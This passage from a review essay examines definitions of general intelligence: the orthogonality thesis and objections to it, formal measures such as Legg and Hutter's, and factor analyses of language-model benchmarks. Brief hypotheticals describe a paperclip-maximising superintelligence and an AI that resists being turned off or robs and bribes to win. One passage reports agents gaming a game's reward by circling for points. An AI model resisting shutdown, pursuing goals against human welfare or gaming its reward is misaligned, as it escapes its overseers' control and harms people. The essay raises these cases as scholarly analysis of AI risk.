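In this sense of "intelligence", the thesis is nearly true by definition, because skill at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals a system has. It could still be false if no system could acquire that skill without having particular goals. The thesis also doesn't imply that every combination of intelligence and goals would be easy to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from it that training a system to be very capable doesn't guarantee that it will value human welfare, or anything else in particular. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026)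 accepts the thesis and treats questioning goals as a matter of wisdom, a separate quality that an intelligent system may lack.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is one of two premises in a standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. The other is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the two premises are both plausible only if they use "intelligence" in different senses, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. The premise about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as far exceeding humans in virtually all domains, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence.

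Müller and Cannon then try each meaning in both premises. If both premises concern general intelligence, there is little reason to think that a superintelligence could have just any goal. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so an intellect that greatly exceeds theirs should be able to do so too. If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, a superhuman system need not be dangerous. AlphaGo is already superhuman at Go but threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, an improved version would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think so far beyond the board wouldn't also ask whether winning at Go matters.

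They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to an army general, who must keep redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general in their example never asks whether the war is worth winning. She considers more and more of the world to serve one goal, as the paperclip maker does. The comparison shows that an agent must revise its intermediate goals to succeed in many environments, but not that it must revise its final goal.

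### Could the paperclip maker change its mind?

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He grants that a superintelligent paperclip maker could reflect on its goal, but argues that it would need a standard of comparison to decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better one. Its only standard is the number of paperclips, and by that standard, switching to preserving ecosystems would almost always be a mistake.

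There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. It also promises to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker agrees. The paperclip maker would agree, because that would leave more paperclips than refusing. Bostrom mentions a more ordinary case, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it in a bargain.

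The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend. He says that for it to fail, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to compel the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three hold but doesn't rule it out.

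Dung gives another reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, which is that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. The paperclip maker might write excellent papers on ethics and still have no motive to act on them. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. Dung points out that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere judgement. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, these philosophers would say that it had not really made a moral judgement, but it would still have killed everyone.

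Dung also appeals to experience with reinforcement learning. Developers can train systems to pursue almost any reward, and some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by circling indefinitely instead of playing as intended. This is good evidence that skill in a narrow domain can serve a pointless goal. Dung leaves open whether the same holds for the far wider abilities of a superintelligence, which developers might be able to produce only with certain kinds of reward.

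In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum discussion prompted by Müller and Cannon's paper, one commenter proposed AIXI-tl, a computationally limited version of AIXI, as an example of a superintelligence with a stable goal. But Müller and Cannon had already noted that such systems can't revise their reward functions, so the example can't show what a system that reflects on its goals would do. Another commenter gave a more relevant example, human beings. People are generally intelligent and able to reflect, yet one devotes years to proving Fermat's last theorem and another to reaching nirvana. This shows that general intelligence is compatible with very different and stable goals, but not that it is compatible with every conceivable goal.

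Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that a system with a single rigid goal could be very intelligent. An agent in the real world can't examine every possible course of action. Even a chess game with 30 options in each of 60 turns could unfold in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. People manage because many competing values, such as hunger, fear and concern for others, direct their attention to what is relevant. Language models have absorbed similar values from human writing, so one asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest using people as a raw material. Heylighen argues that forcing a system to consider only paperclips would remove this guidance and leave it with an impossible search.

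However, a chess program's only goal is to win, and it doesn't examine 10⁸⁸ games either, because it can estimate which positions are promising. The paperclip maker could similarly learn what to pay attention to without caring about any of it for its own sake. Heylighen's account of where language models get their values is more persuasive, but it describes how developers happen to build one kind of system, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about which systems are possible.

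### Open-ended intelligence

All these arguments start with an agent that already has a goal. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that defining a goal means defining a problem, and that general intelligence begins earlier, when the problem takes shape. They argue that a universal goal that includes all others would not avoid this difficulty, because whatever serves some goals harms others. An agent with such a goal would have to both make paperclips and destroy them. In their view, an agent can act intelligently only once it has a particular perspective, and the gradual formation of this perspective is itself a kind of intelligence.

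They raise the same objection to assuming that the boundary between agent and environment is fixed, and that the environment exists in finished form before the agent meets it. They propose the term "open-ended intelligence" for the process by which agents, and the objects and goals that make sense to them, come into being. They would be interested in how paperclips came to matter to the paperclip maker, and whether something else could come to matter to it later.

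Weinbaum and Veitas seem mistaken in saying that Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out environments that contain other intelligent agents, whose goals may emerge only as they interact. Legg and Hutter include every computable environment with limited total reward, and a program can simulate other agents that learn and respond. The objection about the agent's own goals is harder to answer, because the formula takes the agent and the rule for reward as given. But Weinbaum and Veitas offer no way to score their alternative, open-ended intelligence, so only the usual definition can rank agents. They accept that open-ended intelligence "can never be spoken of clearly" and present it as a complement to the usual definition.

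### What an agent would have to do

The three meanings of breadth across goals call for different abilities and different tests.

| Meaning | What the agent must be able to do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving one goal in many environments | Learn how each environment works and revise its intermediate goals to suit | Keep the goal the same and change the environment |
| Pursuing any goal it is given | Work out the goal from instructions or rewards and pursue it, even if it is the opposite of the last one | Keep the environment the same and change the goal |
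| Judging and revising goals | Compare final goals by a standard other than its current goal, and act on the result | Agree on what makes one goal better than another, then see which goals the agent keeps |

The ability to pursue any given goal can conflict with the ability to judge goals. If someone orders a system to melt down a town's water pipes for paperclips, a system that pursues any goal will start work, while one that judges goals may refuse. Legg and Hutter's formula would give the refusal a lower score if the environment rewarded melting the pipes. A definition that rewarded the refusal would need a standard for judging goals, and specialists disagree about whether an objective one exists. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of philosophers who study the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths,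 and about 26 per cent towards the opposite view.

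## Whether breadth can be defined without choosing which tasks count

An objective standard for weighing tasks may be as hard to find as one for judging goals. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid picking tasks by hand by including every computable environment and weighting each one only by its simplicity. If this works, anyone can measure an agent's breadth without first deciding whether chess matters more than cooking. Several mathematical results bear on whether it can work, and Hutter helped prove those that count most strongly against it.

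### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases if their results are averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted equally. Hassabis mentioned this result, the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, in his dispute with LeCun over whether human intelligence is general. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the result for yes-or-no questions, where every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy.

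Suppose a learner has studied many labelled mushrooms and must now predict whether each of two new ones is edible. The true answer could be "no, no", "no, yes", "yes, no" or "yes, yes". Predicting "no, no" gets two right if neither mushroom is edible, one if only one is, and none if both are. If the four answers are equally likely, that prediction averages (2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1 right. The other three predictions also average 1. Studying the old mushrooms doesn't help, because if every possible problem counts equally, any set of labels for them occurs equally often with each of the four answers.

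The tie disappears if some answers are more likely than others. The table compares equal weights with a case in which "no, no" has probability 1/2 and each of the other answers has probability 1/6.

| Prediction | Average number right, equal weights | Average number right, "no, no" more likely |
|---|---|---|
| No, no | 1 | 1.33 |
| No, yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| Yes, yes | 1 | 0.67 |

With the unequal weights, predicting "no, no" gets 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/6 + 1 × 1/6 = 1.33 right on average, twice as many as predicting "yes, yes".

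The theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's formula because the formula gives simpler environments more weight. A thousand "no"s in a row have a much shorter description than almost any other sequence of a thousand answers, so a learner that expects simple patterns, like the one that predicts "no, no" in the last column, has an advantage.

### Equal weights over a finite list

Equal weights are impossible over infinitely many environments, and even over a finite list they can give every agent the same measured intelligence. Hibbard (2008) showed this in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, using environments that are finite state machines. Each has a fixed number of possible states, and its current state and the agent's action determine the reward, the observation and the next state. He assumed that an environment never returns to an earlier state and that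 all machines of the same size count equally. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, every agent then scores 0.5, whether it plans well or presses buttons at random.

The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with an otherwise identical one that gives 0. An agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state, and it can never go back to use what it learned there. Because of this pairing, no action is better than another on average.

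Hibbard's ban on repeated states has a parallel in the physical universe, which he notes cannot repeat a state exactly because of the second law of thermodynamics. He also notes that one estimate limits the universe to 10⁹⁰ bits of information, which would make it a finite state machine too. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments whose past helps predict their future. He proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, which would favour those like the physical world. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it isn't neutral, because it depends on a choice about which world the test should resemble.

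### Comparing methods without averages

Wolpert and Hibbard both average over problems, so their results depend on how they weight the problems. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves related results without averaging. His learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before it appears. It succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Every method fails on far more sequences than it learns. After a method's last mistake, the rest of the sequence is whatever the method predicts, so each finite opening leads to only one sequence that the method gets right from then on. There are only as many finite openings as whole numbers, but the set of all endless sequences is a larger infinity. Each method also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite and learns none of the same sequences. If a method predicts that patterns will continue,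 its twin predicts that they will break, and if sequences have no weights, neither has a wider range of success.

This result is weaker in the setting that matters most for Legg and Hutter, where a computer program generates the sequence. Each learning program then succeeds on an infinite set of sequences and fails on another of the same size. Belot needs a more specialised notion of size to show that failure is still far more common. A simpler argument, which he credits to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, shows at least that no program learns every computable sequence. Running the program and always writing down the digit it didn't predict produces a computable sequence that the program gets wrong at every step. Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which AIXI extends, learns to forecast every computable source of digits, but no program can reliably calculate its forecasts.

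Belot also finds that some methods can be better than others without any weights. For every method, there is another that learns all the same sequences and some new ones, so no method is best. He stresses that his results apply to learners who assume nothing, but a learner who knows the digits come from tosses of a biased coin can easily estimate the bias. He writes that to choose a method of learning is to "make a bet about what the world is like".

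### Is simplicity a good bet?

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real-world problems are not spread evenly over all possibilities, as Wolpert's theorem assumes. If they were, almost none would have a pattern to find. For example, at most one binary string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. They trained neural networks to label photographs and rows of data tables, then used the networks to compress the correct labels. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels took much less space than a plain list, which would almost never happen with labels chosen at random.

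They also found that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns, even in subjects they were not designed for. They turned tables of data on airline delays and online advertising into images, with one pixel for each number, and small networks designed for photographs learned to classify them well. In another experiment, they measured how likely the language model GPT-3 was to produce number sequences that follow a formula, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained copies of GPT-2, with random parameters, produced simple strings of ten binary digits far more often than chance.

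This is good evidence that favouring simplicity works in our world, though it comes from problems that people chose to study, often because they expected to find a pattern. It doesn't support Legg and Hutter's exact weights, because many other weightings also favour simplicity, and what is simple for a neural network may not be simple for a computer program. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can't carry out many short algorithms because they do a limited amount of computation for each input.

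*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is about making decisions with missing data, endorses Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Anyone who also rejects it needs another way to weight the environments, because the formula gives no score without weights.

### How the reference machine affects the ranking

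Even people who agree to favour simplicity have to choose a reference machine, the universal computer on which they measure program lengths. Any universal computer can run another's programs with a translator, so changing machines lengthens any shortest program by at most the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter expected translators between reasonable machines to be short, so they thought the choice hardly mattered. But each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so a translator of only ten bits can change that weight by a factor of about a thousand.

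Hibbard showed that an odd machine can make one environment outweigh all the others combined. He designed a machine that runs a chosen environment when it reads the one-digit program "1" and runs any other environment only if the program begins with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment gets a weight of 1/2. If the string is ten zeros long, all the other environments together weigh at most 1/1,024.

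Suppose the chosen environment is chess. If Deep Blue earns 0.9 at chess and nothing elsewhere, it scores 0.45 overall. A learner that earns only 0.1 at chess but does perfectly in every other environment scores less than 0.051. On Hibbard's machine, Deep Blue counts as far more intelligent than the learner, although Legg and Hutter thought even a crude general learner should outrank Deep Blue.

### Leike and Hutter's proofs

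Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the problem goes much further. They begin with an environment in which only the first action matters. The action "left" leads to "heaven", where every later round gives a reward of 1, and "right" leads to "hell", where every later round gives 0. They scale the rewards so that an eternity in heaven is worth 1.

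They then take an ordinary simplicity weighting, multiply all its weights by 0.001, and give the remaining 0.999 to the heaven-and-hell environment. The result still meets the formal requirements, because every computable environment keeps some weight and the total does not exceed 1. An agent that starts with "left" scores more than 0.999, and an agent that starts with "right" scores less than 0.001, whatever it does afterwards. No agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999, because Leike and Hutter's agents never act at random. An agent that tossed a coin to choose its first action would score about 0.5, but its score would still depend almost entirely on one action.

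The same construction can give AIXI a very low score, even though AIXI has the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Someone who knows AIXI's first action can design a weighting in which that action leads to the minimum reward forever and every other action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

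Changing the reference machine does much less harm to an agent that only makes predictions than to one that acts. A predictor sees the correct answer whatever it predicted, so a bad starting point causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent that acts sees only the results of its own choices, so it may never learn what another action would have brought. It may also be unable to undo a mistake.

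### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's next construction exploits this weakness. They choose any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as doing nothing, and build an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent obeys the rule, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent breaks it. They call a weighting that heavily favours this environment a dogmatic prior, because it makes AIXI follow an arbitrary rule to avoid losing all future reward.

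Suppose the punishing environment has a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture 0.005. AIXI then starts out assigning a probability of about 99 per cent to breaking the rule leading to hell. Obeying the rule never changes this probability, because the two possibilities look identical until AIXI disobeys. The expected value of breaking the rule is at most 0.005 / 0.505, or about 0.0099, so AIXI keeps obeying as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

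An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can stick to a bad rule. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If the prior matches a rule that gets only one digit in three right, AIXI keeps following that rule, even though guessing at random would get half of them right.

The weighting in the intelligence measure can be a dogmatic prior, which favors environments that punish any departure from a chosen rule. The best possible agent for that weighting follows the rule for as long as the rewards matter much, so an agent that always follows it scores almost as high. Leike and Hutter conclude that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, is nearly optimal for some choice of the machine that determines the weighting. The idle agent may earn little reward, but other agents can't earn much more because they are punished for doing anything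 else.

They also constructed a machine that gives every agent the same score, provided the agents care only about a fixed number of rounds. Hibbard had wondered in 2008 whether such a machine could exist. When there are two possible actions, each program begins with a string of binary digits, one for each round, and the machine swaps the agent's action for the other wherever the digit is 1. All such strings have the same weight, so choosing "left" is equally likely to count as "left" or "right". All agents therefore score the same, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

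Dropping the weights altogether doesn't help either. Without them, one agent could count as better than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that, over all computable environments, no agent is ever better than another in this sense. If two agents act differently at some point, one environment leads both to that point and then gives the first maximum reward forever and the second none, while another environment does the reverse. Belot could find methods that beat others outright because his standard ignores early mistakes, however many there are. Early mistakes can't be ignored for an agent that can fall into a trap, because one mistake can permanently reduce its reward.

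### The search for a natural machine

Ruling out bad machines in general requires a definition of what makes a machine natural, and Leike and Hutter knew of none that works. One could object that nobody would use the machines in their examples, and they agree that these are unnatural. The machine that makes all agents equal, for instance, has no program shorter than the number of rounds the agent cares about.

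In 2010, Markus Müller considered how likely one machine is to imitate another, with shorter translators making imitation more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines. Such a distribution could have served as a neutral average of all machines, but he found that none exists.

Another idea is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine. But someone still has to choose the standard machine, and the restriction fails to exclude some of the worst cases. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine behind a dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01 needs a translator of at most seven bits to run the standard machine's programs. A translator in the other direction has to describe the standard machine and the dogmatic rule, and a rule such as "do nothing" is very short.

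At least one standard doesn't depend on the machine. It requires an agent's average performance to eventually approach the best possible from wherever the agent has ended up. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets this standard by exploring extensively, which includes trying actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard after walking into a trap, where the best possible reward may be tiny. A measure of intelligence that gave its top score for meeting this standard would therefore be neutral but not very useful.

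In practice, the choice of machine may matter less than these proofs suggest, since Legg and Veness's ranking of real programs stayed the same when they made small changes to their programming language. But even if several ordinary languages gave the same ranking, that would not prove them neutral, because programmers designed all of them to make certain things easy to write.

### Letting environments vote

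Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that Legg and Hutter's weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or fewer, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had made a similar complaint about environments of four bits or fewer. Changing the reference machine can't remove the problem because, as Hibbard points out, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score on any machine. The same is true of any fixed set of weights with a finite total, since the weights must eventually shrink to almost nothing.

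Alexander therefore replaces the weighted sum with an election. To compare two agents, each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. A small win counts as much as a large one. He defends this by noting that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 would not change anything important about it.

He then needs a rule for counting infinitely many votes. Kenneth Arrow had proved that when the number of voters is finite and there are at least three options, some reasonable requirements can be met only by making one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, other solutions exist, and Alexander uses a mathematical object called an ultrafilter to describe them. An ultrafilter is a list of the groups of environments that can decide an election. It has to satisfy four conditions:

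- The empty group can't win.
- Any group that contains a winning group also wins.
- The environments shared by two winning groups form a winning group.
- For every group, either that group wins or all the remaining environments do.

If no single environment can win alone, no finite group can either. Simple environments therefore can't dominate, because only finitely many fall below any given complexity. The rankings are also transitive. If agent A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, because the environments where both results hold form a winning group.

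The fourth condition has a strange consequence, which appears in Alexander's results on teams. He combines two agents into one that looks at the first number the environment shows it, then acts as agent A if the number is even and as agent B if it is odd. Either the "even" environments or the "odd" ones form a winning group. If the even ones do, the combined agent is exactly as intelligent as A, however good or bad B is. An agent could therefore fail in every odd environment without lowering its measured intelligence. This is a serious flaw in a measure of breadth, because the method can ignore half of an infinite set of tasks.

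Someone also has to choose the ultrafilter, which determines which half wins. Alexander acknowledges that a different ultrafilter, or a different list of environments, can reverse a ranking, and he suggests that different choices may measure different kinds of intelligence. Mathematicians have proved that suitable ultrafilters exist but that nobody can write one down, so the method can't rank real systems. It removes the bias towards simple environments, but it still depends on a choice of tasks, which is now built into an ultrafilter that no one can inspect.

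### AGI relative to a distribution of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that researchers should stop looking for an absolute definition of AGI. He defines it as a relation between an agent and a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. An agent has breadth if it has at least a set probability, such as 95 per cent, of reaching a set score on a task drawn from the distribution. He adds eight further requirements, including learning quickly, transferring what it has learned to new tasks, and accurately estimating its chance of success.

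Majumdar argues that the statement that a system "is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the distribution of tasks, and that the same is true of a forecast of when AGI will arrive. His central proof considers an agent that does well at one task and badly at another. The agent can qualify as AGI under a distribution that contains only the first task and fail under one that contains only the second. This establishes that the distribution matters, but a single task is a poor test of generality, and the proof doesn't show that an agent's status would change between two broad and reasonable distributions.

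Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can disqualify an agent as AGI. His theorem doesn't support this, because the change has to be larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and an agent currently fails on 1 per cent. If a task it can't do makes up 1 per cent of a new distribution and the old tasks make up the rest, the failure rate rises to 1.99 per cent, and the agent still qualifies. No shift of less than four percentage points could disqualify this agent, and arbitrarily small shifts could disqualify only agents that barely pass.

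Another of his theorems undermines part of his conclusion. He proves that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average score an agent can get under any distribution is its score on its worst task. He takes this to mean that every definition needs a distribution. But an agent that scores at least 0.8 on every task averages at least 0.8 under every distribution over that list, so "does well at everything on the list" is a clear definition that needs no weights. It is very strict, like the weakest-ability rules for human abilities, and someone still has to choose the tasks on the list.

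### Breadth over a stated set of tasks

Together these results rule out a neutral measure of breadth over all computable environments. Every ranking depends on a choice of reference machine, ultrafilter or task distribution, and changing the reference machine can reverse the order of two agents. Legg and Hutter hoped to replace the cultural preferences built into human intelligence tests with something more principled. Their formula has the advantage of defining its weighting precisely, but it still favours environments that have short programs on the chosen machine.

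The proofs don't make breadth meaningless or show that every choice of tasks is equally good. Leike and Hutter's examples depend on giving enormous weight to bizarre environments, such as one that punishes an agent forever for its first action. People who want to know whether a system can do office work or learn new games have good reasons to leave such environments out. Goertzel's formula lets an assessor describe the relevant world, and Hendrycks and colleagues list the human abilities they test. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't undermine either approach, because neither gives equal weight to every possible problem.

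A stated set also has to contain more than one task. Alexander proves that for any agent and any single environment without chance events, a second agent can earn the same reward by repeating the first agent's actions from memory and ignoring what happens. A memorized sequence of actions could therefore match the most intelligent agent on a test with only one such environment. This imitation fails when the test includes varied environments that call for different actions.

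Over a stated set of tasks, one agent is also plainly broader than another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some, because it then scores higher under any weighting that gives each task some weight. When each agent does better on some tasks, a tester can still work out how far the ranking depends on the weights. For instance, a system that scores 90 on logic puzzles and 40 on language beats one that scores 60 on both as long as language counts for less than 60 per cent of the total. Someone who thinks language should count for half and someone who thinks it should count for a third would therefore rank the two systems the same way.

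## Whether abilities rise together and whether general systems beat specialised ones

If the same AI systems did best at every task, the choice of weights would hardly matter, because any weighting would rank them in nearly the same order. Researchers have looked for this pattern by comparing the scores of hundreds of language models. If, as the case for specialisation holds, a system with limited resources does best by concentrating on one domain, the leading system in each domain should be a specialist, and training for one task should often harm performance at others.

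### How factor analysis works

Researchers apply factor analysis, the method behind the g factor, to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test that person takes. A correlation of 1 between two benchmarks means that scores on them rise in exact proportion, and a correlation of 0 means that a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. Researchers then look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations.

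A close relative, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If n tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the share of the variation that this total captures is:

Share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With 12 unrelated tests, the share is 8 per cent. It rises to 54 per cent if the correlations between the tests are all 0.5, and to 82 per cent if they are all 0.8.

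The method deals only with differences between models, so a large share doesn't mean that the models are good at anything. If every model scores zero on a test because they all lack an ability, that test doesn't affect the result. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, so comparing those two models could not reveal anything about that ability.

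### Early studies of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82 per cent of the variation, which the researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and the basic skill of predicting the next word. Comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51, so they were related but distinct. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples gave a similar grouping.

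Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models, after removing near-copies, on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 among people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 per cent among people. They had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

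Ilić and Gignac give several reasons for caution about comparing models with people. Models don't get tired or distracted, so their scores are more consistent. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, which made the set narrower than a full human intelligence test. They called their factor "artificial general ability" because the scores might reflect acquired knowledge more than intelligence.

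Gignac and a colleague proposed defining artificial general intelligence by these correlations instead of by a human level of performance. Under that definition, a population of weak models could have general intelligence, but a single model could not demonstrate it, however good it was, because correlations can only be measured across a population.

The two studies disagree about the number of factors partly because they used different tests. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that the method needs a set of tests that covers most relevant aspects of intelligence, and that psychologists took decades to assemble one for people. The number also depends on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) mentions a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors using a less conservative rule.

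### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that one number could describe each model's capability and looked at how well that assumption worked. They wanted a common scale because benchmarks quickly become too easy, so older and newer models rarely take the same ones. Their 179 models and 38 benchmarks could have produced 6,802 scores, but they had only 1,324. They related these scores to capability with an S-shaped curve:

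Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent and a model two units above it scores 88 per cent.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the curve accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average. This is a good result for a single number, but it doesn't establish that models have a single underlying ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what models can do.

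Epoch AI, the research group where Ho works, also directly measured the correlation between models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Three studies from 2026 also found a dominant factor: Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. The table compares them with the earlier studies and with Zhu's analysis of scores from July 2026.

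| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable, because some are shares of all the variation and others are shares of the variation the tests have in common. Zhu and the neuropsychological study took their scores from the same leaderboard, so their results are not independent. Zhu's 96 entries include some models more than once, at different levels of reasoning effort.

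A more varied set of tests seems to give a weaker general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses a set that includes tests of understanding videos and operating a computer, and the largest component explains only about half of the variation in scores.

Zhu's results are also relevant to definitions of AGI based on economically valuable work. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate professional work or multi-step tasks that use software tools. These four did not form a separate factor, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. Ranking these models by practical work would therefore give a similar order to ranking them by academic questions.

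Zhu predicted each of the four benchmarks from the other 11 and found that three factors gave slightly better predictions than one. The average squared error fell by 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The single factor did better with another family of prediction methods.

### Size, release date and training data

A common factor can appear in test scores even when the abilities tested have nothing in common. Suppose coding and translation need separate work, and developers improve both by ten points a year. Models from three successive years score 40, 50 and 60 on both. The two scores correlate perfectly, although work on coding never improves translation.

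Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in benchmark scores. On the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves everything. On the "contingent" explanation, there is no such shared ability, and developers have to pay for each improvement separately. Benchmark scores could look the same in either case, but forecasts of progress depend on which explanation is right.

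Some studies remove the part of each score that a model's size or release date predicts, then measure how much correlation remains. When Kearns did this for size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the largest component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A similar adjustment by Zhu reduced the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. Much of the general factor therefore reflects larger or newer models being better at everything, but a substantial part remains. Kearns's adjusted correlation of 0.48 is about what psychologists find among people, though the tests are different.

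Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. When he included size in the analysis and changed the scale used for scores, he found two large factors, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent of the common variation, instead of a single dominant one. But changing the scale without including size gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent. This is better evidence that the number of factors depends on statistical choices than that general ability is an illusion.

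A larger model might also do better at many tasks because it has more general ability, so size is not really a rival explanation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models. The structure that best predicted answers left out of the analysis had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor was also related to size much more consistently than the raw scores were.

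Neither adjustment removes the effects of similar training. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and checking whether scores on it correlate with scores on the others. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual for them.

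### Uneven abilities

Abilities can be uneven even when there is a strong general factor. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its second component, which it named "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. Models with high scores on this component tend to be good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

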